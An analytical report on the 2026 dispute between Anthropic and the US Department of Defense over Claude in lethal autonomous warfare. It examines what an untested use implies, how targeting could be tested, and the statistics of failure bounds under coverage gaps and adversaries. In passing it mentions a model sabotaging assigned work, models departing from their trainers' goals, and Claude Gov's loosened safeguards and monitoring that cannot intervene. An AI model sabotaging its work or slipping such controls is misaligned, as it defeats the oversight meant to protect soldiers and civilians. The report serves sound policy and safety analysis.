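# Reliability of frontier language models in lethal autonomous warfare: what untested use means for developers

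## The 2026 dispute over Claude and autonomous weapons

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over limits on the Department's use of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic supplied Claude on condition that nobody used it for lethal force without human oversight or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted a contract without those conditions. Anthropic refused, the Department declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In its complaint, Anthropic said it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and had no confidence that the model would work reliably or safely for that purpose.

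The lawsuit turns mostly on free speech and procurement law. The statement about testing is a claim about what a developer knows of its own product, and it would matter just as much if nobody had gone to court. (The Department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and both names appear in the documents.)

### Language models, agents and evaluations

Claude is a frontier large language model, meaning it is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developers train it on enormous collections of text, from which it learns statistical patterns in language, and then train it further to give useful and acceptable answers. When a user types a request, called a prompt, the model produces a reply piece by piece.

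Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains that the model draws each response from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. No programmer writes rules that fix the reply. Some responses, called hallucinations, are false but confidently worded. The government did not contest the general point, and Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists among the undisputed facts that such models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them or reproduce mistaken judgments from their training data.

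On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, so that its text triggers actions such as running a search, executing code or sending a command to another service. The agent uses the result to produce its next step and continues, sometimes with very little direction from the user. The tool can be a web browser or, in principle, the flight controls of a drone. Anthropic told the court that agents carry higher risks than chatbots, and Judge Lin treated that as undisputed too.

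An evaluation tests a model by giving it a set of tasks and scoring what it does, often against a known answer or a person doing the same work. To test whether a model can summarise intercepted messages, for instance, evaluators might give it several hundred that analysts have already summarised and count how many of its summaries leave out or invent something important. The result is a success rate on those messages. The Department and outside cloud companies evaluate each new version of Claude, using prompts that imitate real applications, before the Department approves it for operational use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises these evaluations.

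### Autonomous weapons and the roles a model could have

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense policy directive usually cited as Directive 3000.09, sets the official US terminology. A weapon is fully autonomous under its definition if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from an operator. DefenseScoop (2023) quoted the definition when the current version took effect. The definition also includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, provided they do not need the operator in order to fire.

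Many writers prefer to describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they do not all use these terms the same way. An analysis in Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the weapons that the Department calls semi-autonomous. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, instead applies "semi-autonomous" to "on the loop".

Such weapons already exist. *Warfare* gives three examples: the sentry gun, which can fire at anything that moves in a given area; the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship; and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. Existing autonomous weapons generally do not run on language models. The Phalanx has been at sea since about 1980, decades before the first large language model. Iron Dome finds an object by radar and uses measurements such as its direction and speed to decide whether it is a viable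 target.

A language model would come to the battlefield by a different route, as a general-purpose agent adapted for military work. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January includes a project called "Agent Network" to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the execution of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Decision support differs from attacking autonomously, but how much it differs depends on what the model does and what it leaves to people.

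Suppose that a surveillance drone films a line of trucks on a road at night. A language model could have any of four roles in what happens next:

- Analysing intelligence. The model combines the footage with intercepted messages and older reports, and writes a summary for an officer to read.
- Recommending targets. The model ranks the trucks among other possible targets and proposes a strike. Officers decide whether to order it, and other people and systems carry it out.
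- Controlling a weapon under human approval. The model steers an armed drone towards the trucks and proposes an attack, and the drone holds its fire until a person confirms.
- Selecting and attacking alone. Someone launches the drone with a general instruction. The model determines which vehicles are military and fires.

The model might make the same mistake in every role, such as classifying a fuel tanker as a missile launcher. An analyst may notice the error in a summary, and an officer may notice it in a list of targets or when approving a strike, given enough time and information. When the model selects and attacks targets alone, no one has to check the target before the drone fires.

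Anthropic's restriction applies only to selecting and attacking targets. Its terms for the Department expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and Fortune (2026) reported that the military was using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran. Some critics think the company set the limit in the wrong place. Four rights organisations filed a brief in the case in support of neither side. Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) summarises their argument that a ban on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from the semi-autonomous AI the Department already uses.

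The line is also less sharp than the four roles make it look. Anthropic's wording is lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". A gun that fires by itself while a sailor stands by to switch it off is autonomous under the Department's definition, but a lawyer could fairly argue that it has human oversight. The sailor might not be able to react in time, however, and *Warfare* notes that engineers often design these systems for situations in which human oversight is impractical.

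### From classified work to the lawsuits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, at first through contractors that built it into classified systems. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that refuses fewer requests than the commercial one. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

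The restriction on autonomous warfare was in force throughout as part of the usage policy, the contract terms in which a developer lists what customers may not do with its model. For the Department's work, the policy was only a promise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not technically enforce it or directly see how the Department used the model.

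In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department began negotiating over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary who handled the talks, that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. He said the company was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

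Michael saw the restriction as an obstacle to planning. In a podcast interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he recalled presenting the company with scenarios that included a drone swarm and a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for each. He considered this unworkable because nobody could predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account. The missile scenario also shows how broad the term "autonomous" is, since a machine that intercepts a missile in space need not judge who is a civilian.

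On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In the memorandum setting out the AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also set a target of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what people intend. So the Department was asking suppliers to lift their limits on use while it shortened the time for checking each new model.

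Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", praised Claude's capabilities, and gave the company until the afternoon of February 27 to accept. Otherwise, the Department would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

The refusal came on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails such weapons need do not yet exist. Amodei still considered partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. Amodei added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research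 to make the models more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

The Department said it did not want what Anthropic was refusing to supply. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as the Associated Press' *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026) reported. Parnell objected to a company dictating the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. Judging by these public statements, neither side was proposing to let Claude kill on its own in 2026. But Parnell described only what the Department intended at the time, and the clause it wanted would have left later uses to the law and to its own policy, which regulates autonomous weapons but does not forbid them. Michael said in the podcast that the Department needed a partner willing to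 work on autonomy, because "someday it'll be real".

On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Department and other agencies that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation the same day and signed the formal determination on March 3. In 2010 Congress created the power to make such designations to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, and Anthropic said it knew of no domestic company that had received the label before. On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in the federal district court in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026).

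Anthropic has since won in California and lost in Washington, where the judges upheld a separate designation under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By early December, the court had not announced a decision.

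Nothing the full court does will settle how Claude would behave in control of a weapon. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI all accepted the Department's terms, so other developers face the same problem. A model that nobody has tested for a task may do it well, or it may fail in ways that nobody has looked for. What does the lack of testing imply for safety?

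## What a developer means by saying a use was never tested

A lack of testing alone implies very little about safety. Claude might attack the right trucks every time, or it might attack the first moving object it detects. But Anthropic made other claims to the court besides saying it had run no tests, and its statements need different kinds of evidence.

### No evidence, no confidence and known incapacity

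In paragraph 3 of its complaint, Anthropic wrote that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and currently lacked confidence that Claude would work reliably or safely there. In paragraph 76 it added that it had not developed Claude or the Claude Gov models for this use. It then made the stronger claim that, at least for now, Claude is "simply not capable of performing such tasks responsibly without human oversight". On February 26, Amodei had made a broader claim that also covered competitors' models, calling frontier AI systems in general "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons.

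These statements make three separate claims: that Anthropic has no evidence of how Claude performs in this role, that it has no confidence Claude would perform well, and that it knows Claude would perform too badly to use.

The claim of no evidence concerns Anthropic's own conduct, which the company is better placed to describe than the conduct of others. The Department runs its own evaluations, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the prompts the Department uses. Anthropic might not know if a military laboratory had tested Claude as a drone pilot.

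If the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the weapon, a lack of evidence is enough reason to lack confidence, even without any belief that Claude would fail. Similarly, someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom should have no confidence that it is safe to eat, even though it may well be.

Known incapacity is much harder to establish, since the absence of a test cannot show that the model would have failed it. Direct evidence would come from running Claude in realistic trials and watching it fail too often. Evidence about one part of the job could also be enough. If Claude cannot tell a fuel tanker from a missile launcher in night footage, it cannot safely choose among the trucks, however well it plans a route. (The reverse does not hold: a model could pass a test of every part and still fail when it has to do them all together.)

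Anthropic mostly relied on a more general argument that Claude would sometimes make mistakes with a weapon because it hallucinates and its answers vary. This is surely right, but soldiers and existing weapons make mistakes too. To show that Claude is not reliable enough, one needs an estimate of how often it would err in this task and a limit on how often is acceptable. Anthropic's public statements contain neither figure.

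The possible consequences of an error explain why the limit should be strict. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic argued that Claude was unsafe for this use because an error could kill US service members or civilians. Judge Lin described the company's view similarly in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the ruling that first blocked the government's measures in March. She also wrote that Anthropic based its belief on Claude's "training and testing". Anthropic had never tested Claude for this use, but the two statements are consistent if it was extrapolating from tests of other tasks. Whether those results carry over to weapons is a separate question.

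The claim in paragraph 76 depends on what "responsibly" means. If using a weapon responsibly requires good evidence that it works, the lack of tests is enough to prove the claim. But the claim is then about the people who would deploy Claude, and it leaves open how well Claude can tell one truck from another. Amodei's "not reliable enough", by contrast, is an empirical claim about how often the models would fail. It may be true, but Amodei published no measurements to support it.

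### What testing for a use involves

A developer could test a model on photographs, maps and military vocabulary and still truthfully say it had never tested the model for attacking targets. To test for a use, the developer has to define the task and the environment, decide what counts as failure, collect cases that represent real use, find a way to score results, and set a passing threshold. It then has to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

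Developers do test models on software repair, where a supervising engineer usually reads each repair before accepting it. The model receives a copy of a program and a report of a fault, and it may read, change and run the files. It fails if the fault remains or if the repair breaks something else. As test cases, developers can use several hundred faults that programmers have already reported and fixed in real projects. Those programmers usually wrote automated checks to confirm their repairs, so developers can score the model's repair within minutes by running the same checks. The threshold can be modest, because a bad repair that the engineer rejects wastes only some time. When a new model comes out, developers run all the tests again, perhaps overnight.

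Such a test has flaws. For example, the checks may pass a repair that an experienced engineer would reject. But each step is possible, and most require few resources.

In the example of the drone above the line of trucks, Claude chooses the targets and fires. "Attack the military vehicles on this road" does not yet define a task to test. The testers must specify the drone's cameras and weapons, the weather, the rules of engagement (a commander's instructions on when force is allowed), and whether the drone can still reach its base. They must also decide what Claude receives, which might be the raw video or only a list of vehicles that another program has detected. A good result with one of these inputs would be little evidence of how Claude would perform with the other.

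Claude could fail in several ways, and avoiding one failure can make another more likely. It could kill civilians, fire on friendly troops, let a missile launcher escape, hesitate until the chance has gone, or refuse to fire at all. A model that always refuses will never kill a civilian, so a test that counted only civilian deaths would give a perfect score to a useless weapon. Someone has to decide how much each error should count, which is as much a military and moral decision as a technical one.

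#### Data and simulators

The next difficulty is getting test cases. Anthropic would need sensor recordings from many attacks and reliable information about what was on the ground. Armed forces hold most of these recordings and keep many secret. The most important cases are also among the rarest, such as soldiers trying to surrender, an ambulance in the middle of a convoy, or farmers driving an old army truck. Testers cannot stage these with live weapons and real people.

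Testers would therefore need a simulator that shows Claude realistic images and responds to each of its commands. It would have to include an enemy who jams signals and disguises vehicles, since an enemy who learns how the model works will look for ways to fool it. To check whether the simulator resembles a battlefield, the testers would have to compare it with recordings of real fighting, which they lacked to begin with.

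Secrecy makes testing harder but not impossible. According to its brief, Anthropic obtained Top Secret clearances for its facilities and staff after 18 months of vetting. The company also told the California court that in 2024 it became the first frontier AI developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. But a clearance does not entitle a company to footage of air strikes, which the Department would have to provide.

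#### Scoring an attack

In the software test, the automated checks supply the right answers, known as the ground truth. After an air strike there may be no agreed ground truth, because the explosion can destroy the evidence of what a truck was carrying, and armies and outside investigators often disagree about who died. A simulator avoids this problem because its designers know what they put in each truck, but the usefulness of the score depends on how accurately they have modeled war.

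Some of the answers are legal judgments. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and there is no formula for deciding what is excessive. The testers could give the same cases to a panel of military lawyers and compare Claude's decisions with theirs, but where the lawyers disagreed, there would be no answer to score against. The panel would also have to judge each decision by the information available at the time, since a lawful attack can harm more civilians than expected and a reckless one can happen to hit only soldiers.

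One possible standard for a passing score is that Claude makes serious errors no more often than trained people in the same position, but applying it requires testing those people under the same conditions. Showing statistically that Claude meets any strict limit also requires a great many test cases.

Finally, nobody can assume that a model's test results will hold for its successor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model the way a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. This helps testers, because the deployed model stays fixed and cannot degrade on its own, but each new model needs its own testing. Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release would leave about a month for that testing, which for weapons may include flight trials.

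Anthropic would therefore have needed the Department's data and its decisions about acceptable error to test Claude for this use. Adding an item to its usual evaluations would not have been enough. This affects who is to blame for the gap in testing.

### How the usage policy handles untested uses

Anthropic states its doubts about particular uses in its usage policy. The company told the court that the policy covers, among other risky uses, those for which Claude "has not been developed" or is not ready. This part of the policy is somewhat like the warnings on a medicine. A drug that regulators approved for adults may also be safe for infants, but the manufacturer cannot say so without trials in infants.

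The comparison is limited because a medicine's label lists the uses for which the manufacturer has evidence, while a usage policy lists forbidden uses and leaves everything else open, tested or not. Uses are also forbidden for different reasons. Anthropic bars customers from using Claude for human trafficking, surely not because Claude might do it unreliably. The policy does not distinguish uses the company considers beyond Claude's abilities from those it considers wrong, so readers cannot infer anything about test results from the presence of autonomous warfare on the list.

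The usage policy is one of three layers of protection that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in its August ruling. The other two are alignment training, which makes Claude more likely to follow human values and intentions, and automatic safeguards, which watch for harmful activity while people use the model and can sometimes step in.

All three are weaker, or at least looser, in Claude Gov. Anthropic trained it to refuse less. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some of its prompts refused because it was using the commercial model. Claude Gov's monitoring gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The government's version of the usage policy has fewer restrictions. For instance, it permitted offensive cyber operations.

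The ban on autonomous warfare remained only as a term of the contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that it can influence how its models work for the Department only before deployment. If an officer had connected Claude Gov to an armed drone, no safeguard run by Anthropic would have stopped it. Claude itself might have refused, but there is also no public test of whether it would, or at what point in an attack.

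The arrangement also prevents Anthropic from learning much from military use. The developer of a commercial product can study the misuse its monitoring catches and the complaints users send. On the Department's systems, Anthropic learns what the Department chooses to tell it, so even years of successful operation would not necessarily give the company evidence about this use.

### Did Anthropic choose not to know?

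An obvious objection is that a developer that declines to run a test should not be able to cite its ignorance as a reason for refusing. Anthropic knows Claude better than anyone, has worked in classified settings, and could at least have built a rough simulation. Its rules also make it harder for others to run such tests. Its current *Usage Policy* forbids customers from developing or operating software for testing weapons, including targeting software. A customer who connected Claude to a gun to measure its accuracy would breach the policy unless a special government contract allowed it.

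A company might also prefer not to know how well its model performs, because good results would make it harder to refuse the Department and competitors could quote bad ones. A more respectable reason not to test is that a good simulator for testing a model at attacking targets is also good for training it to attack them.

Anthropic's best reply to the charge that it chose not to know is its offer of joint research on reliability, which Amodei says the Department did not accept. The offer weakens the charge without refuting it. Since the Department controls most of the data and would have to set the standard for acceptable error, its refusal would explain much of the gap. But improving reliability is not quite the same as measuring it, and Amodei did not say what the research would have included or who would have had access to the results.

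If Anthropic deliberately avoided the tests, its excuse for not having run them is weaker, but the drone poses the same unknown risk to people near the road whoever is to blame. The objection is still a reason to demand that someone run the tests.

#### Most uses are untested

A second objection is that no developer separately tests every use of a general-purpose model. People ask Claude to draft wedding speeches, plan irrigation systems and explain letters from the tax office. If "never tested" were reason enough to forbid a use, Anthropic would have to forbid most of what its customers do.

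The lack of tests therefore cannot be the whole reason for the restriction. Anthropic points to the severity of the possible harm, which distinguishes autonomous warfare from the wedding speech. A bad speech embarrasses someone who could have read it first, whereas a missile cannot be called back and nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect. A developer should want more evidence in advance when the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse.

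Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies a similar principle to civilian uses. It requires no special precautions for ordinary tasks, but if a customer uses Claude to recommend a medical treatment, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone relies on it. In an autonomous attack, the harm is severe and no one reviews the model's decision before it is carried out.

But a serious mistake in an intelligence summary can also lead to a strike on the wrong building, and Anthropic allows Claude to write intelligence summaries. Severity therefore does not fully separate this use from lethal autonomous warfare. If officers rarely catch such mistakes, the two uses are more alike than the policy makes them look.

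#### A moral refusal in technical language

Some officials suspect that Anthropic is using reliability to cover a moral objection. Lawfare, a legal publication that followed the hearings, summarised the government's worry as hidden guardrails that serve the company's "private view of morality". Semafor reported Michael saying that he does not want defence contractors designing weapons with a model whose "policy bias" comes from Anthropic's culture and its constitution, a document setting out the values it wants Claude to have. He told Pirate Wires, an opinionated technology outlet, that the company's two restrictions were "red herrings".

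Some of Anthropic's own statements support its critics. It told the court that dropping the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values" and undercut its identity, which are not technical reasons. In paragraph 3 of the complaint, Anthropic says it had also never tested Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But when Amodei explained that restriction in February, the main reason he gave was that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, an objection that good test results would not remove. Anthropic therefore applies "never tested" to at least one use that it refuses mostly for other reasons.

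On weapons, by contrast, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's objection is about reliability. In the same statement, Amodei did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently. In an email to Michael on January 15, he attributed Anthropic's proposed limits to what it knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Edge cases are unusual situations in which a system that normally works may fail, and failure modes are the ways it fails. The email was private when Amodei wrote it, so it is somewhat better evidence of his reasons than a press statement would be. But it lists no actual failures, so it does not show that Claude is incapable of the task.

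During the dispute, Anthropic also entered a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, Claude would have translated a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and coordinated the drones, while people could monitor the system and shut it down. Claude's proposed role did not include targeting or weapons decisions. The Pentagon did not select the proposal, as NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* also reported.

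A company with a moral objection to all military drones would not have entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Google got through the first selection but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Anthropic's bid is consistent with the letter of its restriction, but it is harder to reconcile with a general worry about Claude's errors, because a model that misinterprets a spoken order could send a swarm to the wrong village without choosing a target.

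In an interview reported by SecurityWeek, Michael recalled exceptions for missile defence and a drone swarm. He also said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception. In its brief, Anthropic denied ever saying it wanted an approval role in operational decisions. If Michael's account is right, it weakens the argument from testing, because a telephone call produces no new evidence about what Claude can do.

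An exception for missile defence would be easier to justify if Anthropic had agreed to it in advance. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has a narrower task than one that chooses among trucks. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) describes emails in which Michael told Amodei that the Department does not divide weapons into defensive and offensive ones. A tester has to separate the two tasks because they involve different cases and different kinds of failure, though it may be sensible for a military planner not to. There is no public record of Anthropic testing Claude for missile defence either.

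Anthropic could settle much of this argument by saying which test results would change its mind. A company whose concern is reliability should be able to specify a task, a standard and an acceptable error rate, even if it expects no model to meet these criteria for years. Anthropic has not published any such criteria. Until it does, outsiders, and perhaps the company itself, cannot fully separate its technical judgment from its values.

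### Whether newer models have changed the judgment

The complaint dates from March 2026, when Anthropic's latest models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It contains the words "currently" and "at present", so the judgment could stop being true as models improve.

Anthropic's published safety reports do not supply the missing evidence of reliability in autonomous weapons. System cards, the documents that developers release with new models, can be misleading because they often include a section on weapons. In the cards for Anthropic's 2025 models, those sections cover misuse, such as whether Claude could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger that a model might sabotage the work people give it. Both subjects matter to an army, but a model that refuses to help terrorists and has no hidden aims can still mistake a tanker for a launcher.

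The clearest sign of the company's later position is the usage policy that took effect on November 12. The spring version barred customers from designing or developing "weaponization and delivery processes", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a third-party record. The new version names software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and forbids customers to arm drones. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it added the detail because people had tried to use its models to write guidance and control software for weapons. So although the rules for ordinary customers became more explicit as the models improved, Anthropic did not cite any new finding about reliability.

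The new policy also has rules for machines that Claude controls. The main ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, are that an operator must be able to watch and stop dangerous equipment and that the equipment must stay safe if Claude disconnects. The policy itself adds that limits on things like speed and force must not depend on the model's output. These are civilian rules, and some would be hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, since one reason for building such weapons is that they can continue an attack after an enemy jams the link to their operators.

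Government customers can still negotiate different terms, because Anthropic reserves the right to adapt its restrictions to a government's mission if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. It could therefore permit the use of its models in autonomous warfare without changing its public policy, and the policy does not require it to publish any test results if it does.

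## How much a set of tests can show about failure in use

Suppose a developer tested its model for attacking targets, and the model chose the right vehicle every time. How much this shows about the next real attack can be worked out partly by arithmetic. The same arithmetic applies to anything that either succeeds or fails on each use, such as a fuse or a flight computer.

### What a clean test record shows

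Let p be the model's failure rate, the share of attacks it gets wrong. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in another, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For 299 trials, that chance falls to slightly less than 5%.

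The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. To find it for a clean record, set the probability of that record to 5% and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Unless n is small, this is very close to 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
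| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Each tenfold reduction in the upper bound on the failure rate requires about ten times as many trials. A single failure also increases the number needed, so testers who see one failure need 473 trials in total to rule out a 1% failure rate. The 95% confidence level describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this particular model is good enough, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

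With no trials, n is zero, so the probability of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, equals 1 whatever the failure rate p is. An empty record is therefore compatible with every failure rate, and the upper bound is 100%. This does not imply that the model would fail every time, or even often.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failure. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who knows nothing else about it should give it even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. To give it the same odds of running for a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

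The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both conditions are easy to break. Testers who take 299 frames from one video of the trucks have something closer to one trial than 299, because whatever confuses the model in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Engineers use the term "operational profile" for the situations a system will meet in use and the probability of each. The bound applies to real use if testers draw their trials at random from this profile, but if they draw them from elsewhere, it covers only the conditions they sampled, such as the clear nights in a simulator that has no other weather.

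### Situations the tests leave out

Testers can calculate the effect of a gap in testing by dividing the operational profile into kinds of situation. Each kind has a weight w, which is its share of real use, and an upper bound u on its failure rate, which is 1 if nobody has tested that kind. The total failure rate is at most the sum of w × u over all the kinds.

Suppose that 95% of a drone's attacks will take place in conditions the testers have covered, with a bound of 0.1%, and that the other 5% will take place in conditions they have not tested, such as heavy snow. The bound on the total is

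0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095

or about 5.1%. The untested part contributes 5 percentage points of this and the tested part less than a tenth of a point. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that it is.

The calculation also shows where to spend effort. The testers could run another 27,000 or so clean trials in the conditions they already know, which would tighten the bound there from 0.1% to 0.01% and reduce the total bound from 5.1% to 5.0%. Or they could run 299 clean trials in snow, which would reduce the total to about 0.15%. (Strictly, two 95% bounds are certain to hold together only with 90% confidence. To keep 95% overall, the testers could use 97.5% for each, which takes 368 trials in snow instead of 299.)

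Coverage is the share of the operational profile that a set of tests represents, 95% in this example. For a weapon, this number will often be a guess. The designers of a lift can count how often people press each button, but nobody knows what share of attacks in the next war will involve snow, ambulances, or a type of vehicle the enemy has not yet built. If the untested share is really 20%, the bound is about 20%, and the test results will not show the mistake.

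#### When an opponent chooses the situation

A weighted average of test results makes sense if the weather and other factors that don't depend on the model's weaknesses determine which situations arise. But an enemy will try to create situations in which the model fails. If snow confuses the drones, the enemy will move its launchers when it snows, and if the model has never seen a launcher under a farm tarpaulin, the enemy will start hiding launchers under tarpaulins.

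The enemy changes the weights in the formula. If it can steer half of all attacks into untested situations, the bound in the example rises from 5.1% to about 53%. If it can steer all of them, the bound is 100%, however good the tests in ordinary conditions are. When the enemy has complete control over the situation, the bound is the highest u on the list.

Even under the tested conditions, a model can fail more often in use than it did in testing. A failure rate of 0.1% is an average over many scenes. Each attack that goes wrong gives the enemy evidence about which scenes cause the model to fail, and an enemy that identifies one can reproduce it.

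Real enemies cannot fully control the conditions the drones face. They may not know what the testers left out, disguises take time and money, and they cannot change the weather. The side with the drones can also change its methods. The worst case is therefore an upper limit on the damage rather than a forecast. But planners who rely on the average have to make the implausible assumption that the enemy will not look for weak points.

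#### When tests and use have different proportions

Tests sometimes cover every kind of situation but in the wrong proportions. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training or tests and those that arise in use. If no situation is more than B times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most B times the failure rate in the tests.

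Suppose that 10% of the test attacks took place at night but 60% of the real ones will, and that the tests match real use in every other respect. Then B is 6. If the model failed in 0.1% of the tests, then at worst all those failures happened at night, and the failure rate at night was 1%. With 60% of real attacks at night, the overall failure rate in real use would be 0.6%, six times the rate in the tests.

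To prove it in general, let t(x) be the probability of situation x in the tests, r(x) its probability in real use, and f(x) the probability that the model fails there. The failure rate in the tests is the sum of t(x) × f(x) over all situations, and the failure rate in use is the sum of r(x) × f(x). Since r(x) is never more than B × t(x), the failure rate in use is never more than B times the failure rate in the tests.

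Keeping the bound for real use at 0.1% would therefore take about 18,000 clean trials with these proportions, six times the number in the table. Running a larger share of the tests at night would take fewer trials. But if a situation occurs in use and never in the tests, t(x) is zero and no value of B is large enough. Tests of other situations can't limit the failure rate in that one, however many are run. Any limit on the total failure rate then depends on knowing how rare the untested situation is.

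The proof also assumes that f(x) is the same in the simulator as on the battlefield. If a simulated truck is easier to recognise than a real one, the two are different situations, even if the testers label them the same.

### Coverage when the input is language

All these bounds require a list of the situations the system could face, which is hard to write when the system is a language model. The drone's input could include an order in ordinary English, a page of rules of engagement, intercepted messages and a description of the video. The possible inputs are practically infinite, and hardly any exact combination will occur both in a test and in use. Testers therefore have to group inputs and assume that the model performs about equally well throughout each group.

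A bridge that holds at 10 tonnes and at 20 will also hold at 15. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events and a small change in the input can change the output completely. A language model could likewise respond completely differently to a rephrased order.

One response is to judge a set of tests by what it activates inside the model rather than by its inputs. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, and testers can measure the share of them that the tests activate above some threshold. This measure, neuron coverage, comes from research on image recognition and is loosely like the share of an ordinary program's lines that have run. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of it on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and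 LLaMA.

The measures tracked simple variety. Test sets with more varied inputs scored higher in 26 of the 33 combinations examined, and test sets with more categories did so in 30. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. A high score is therefore a sign that the tests are varied, but gives very little indication of whether they would expose mistakes. Using the measures to generate new tests increased the number of error-causing inputs by only a few percent. The models in the study are also much smaller than a frontier model, and counting neurons in a larger one takes more computation.

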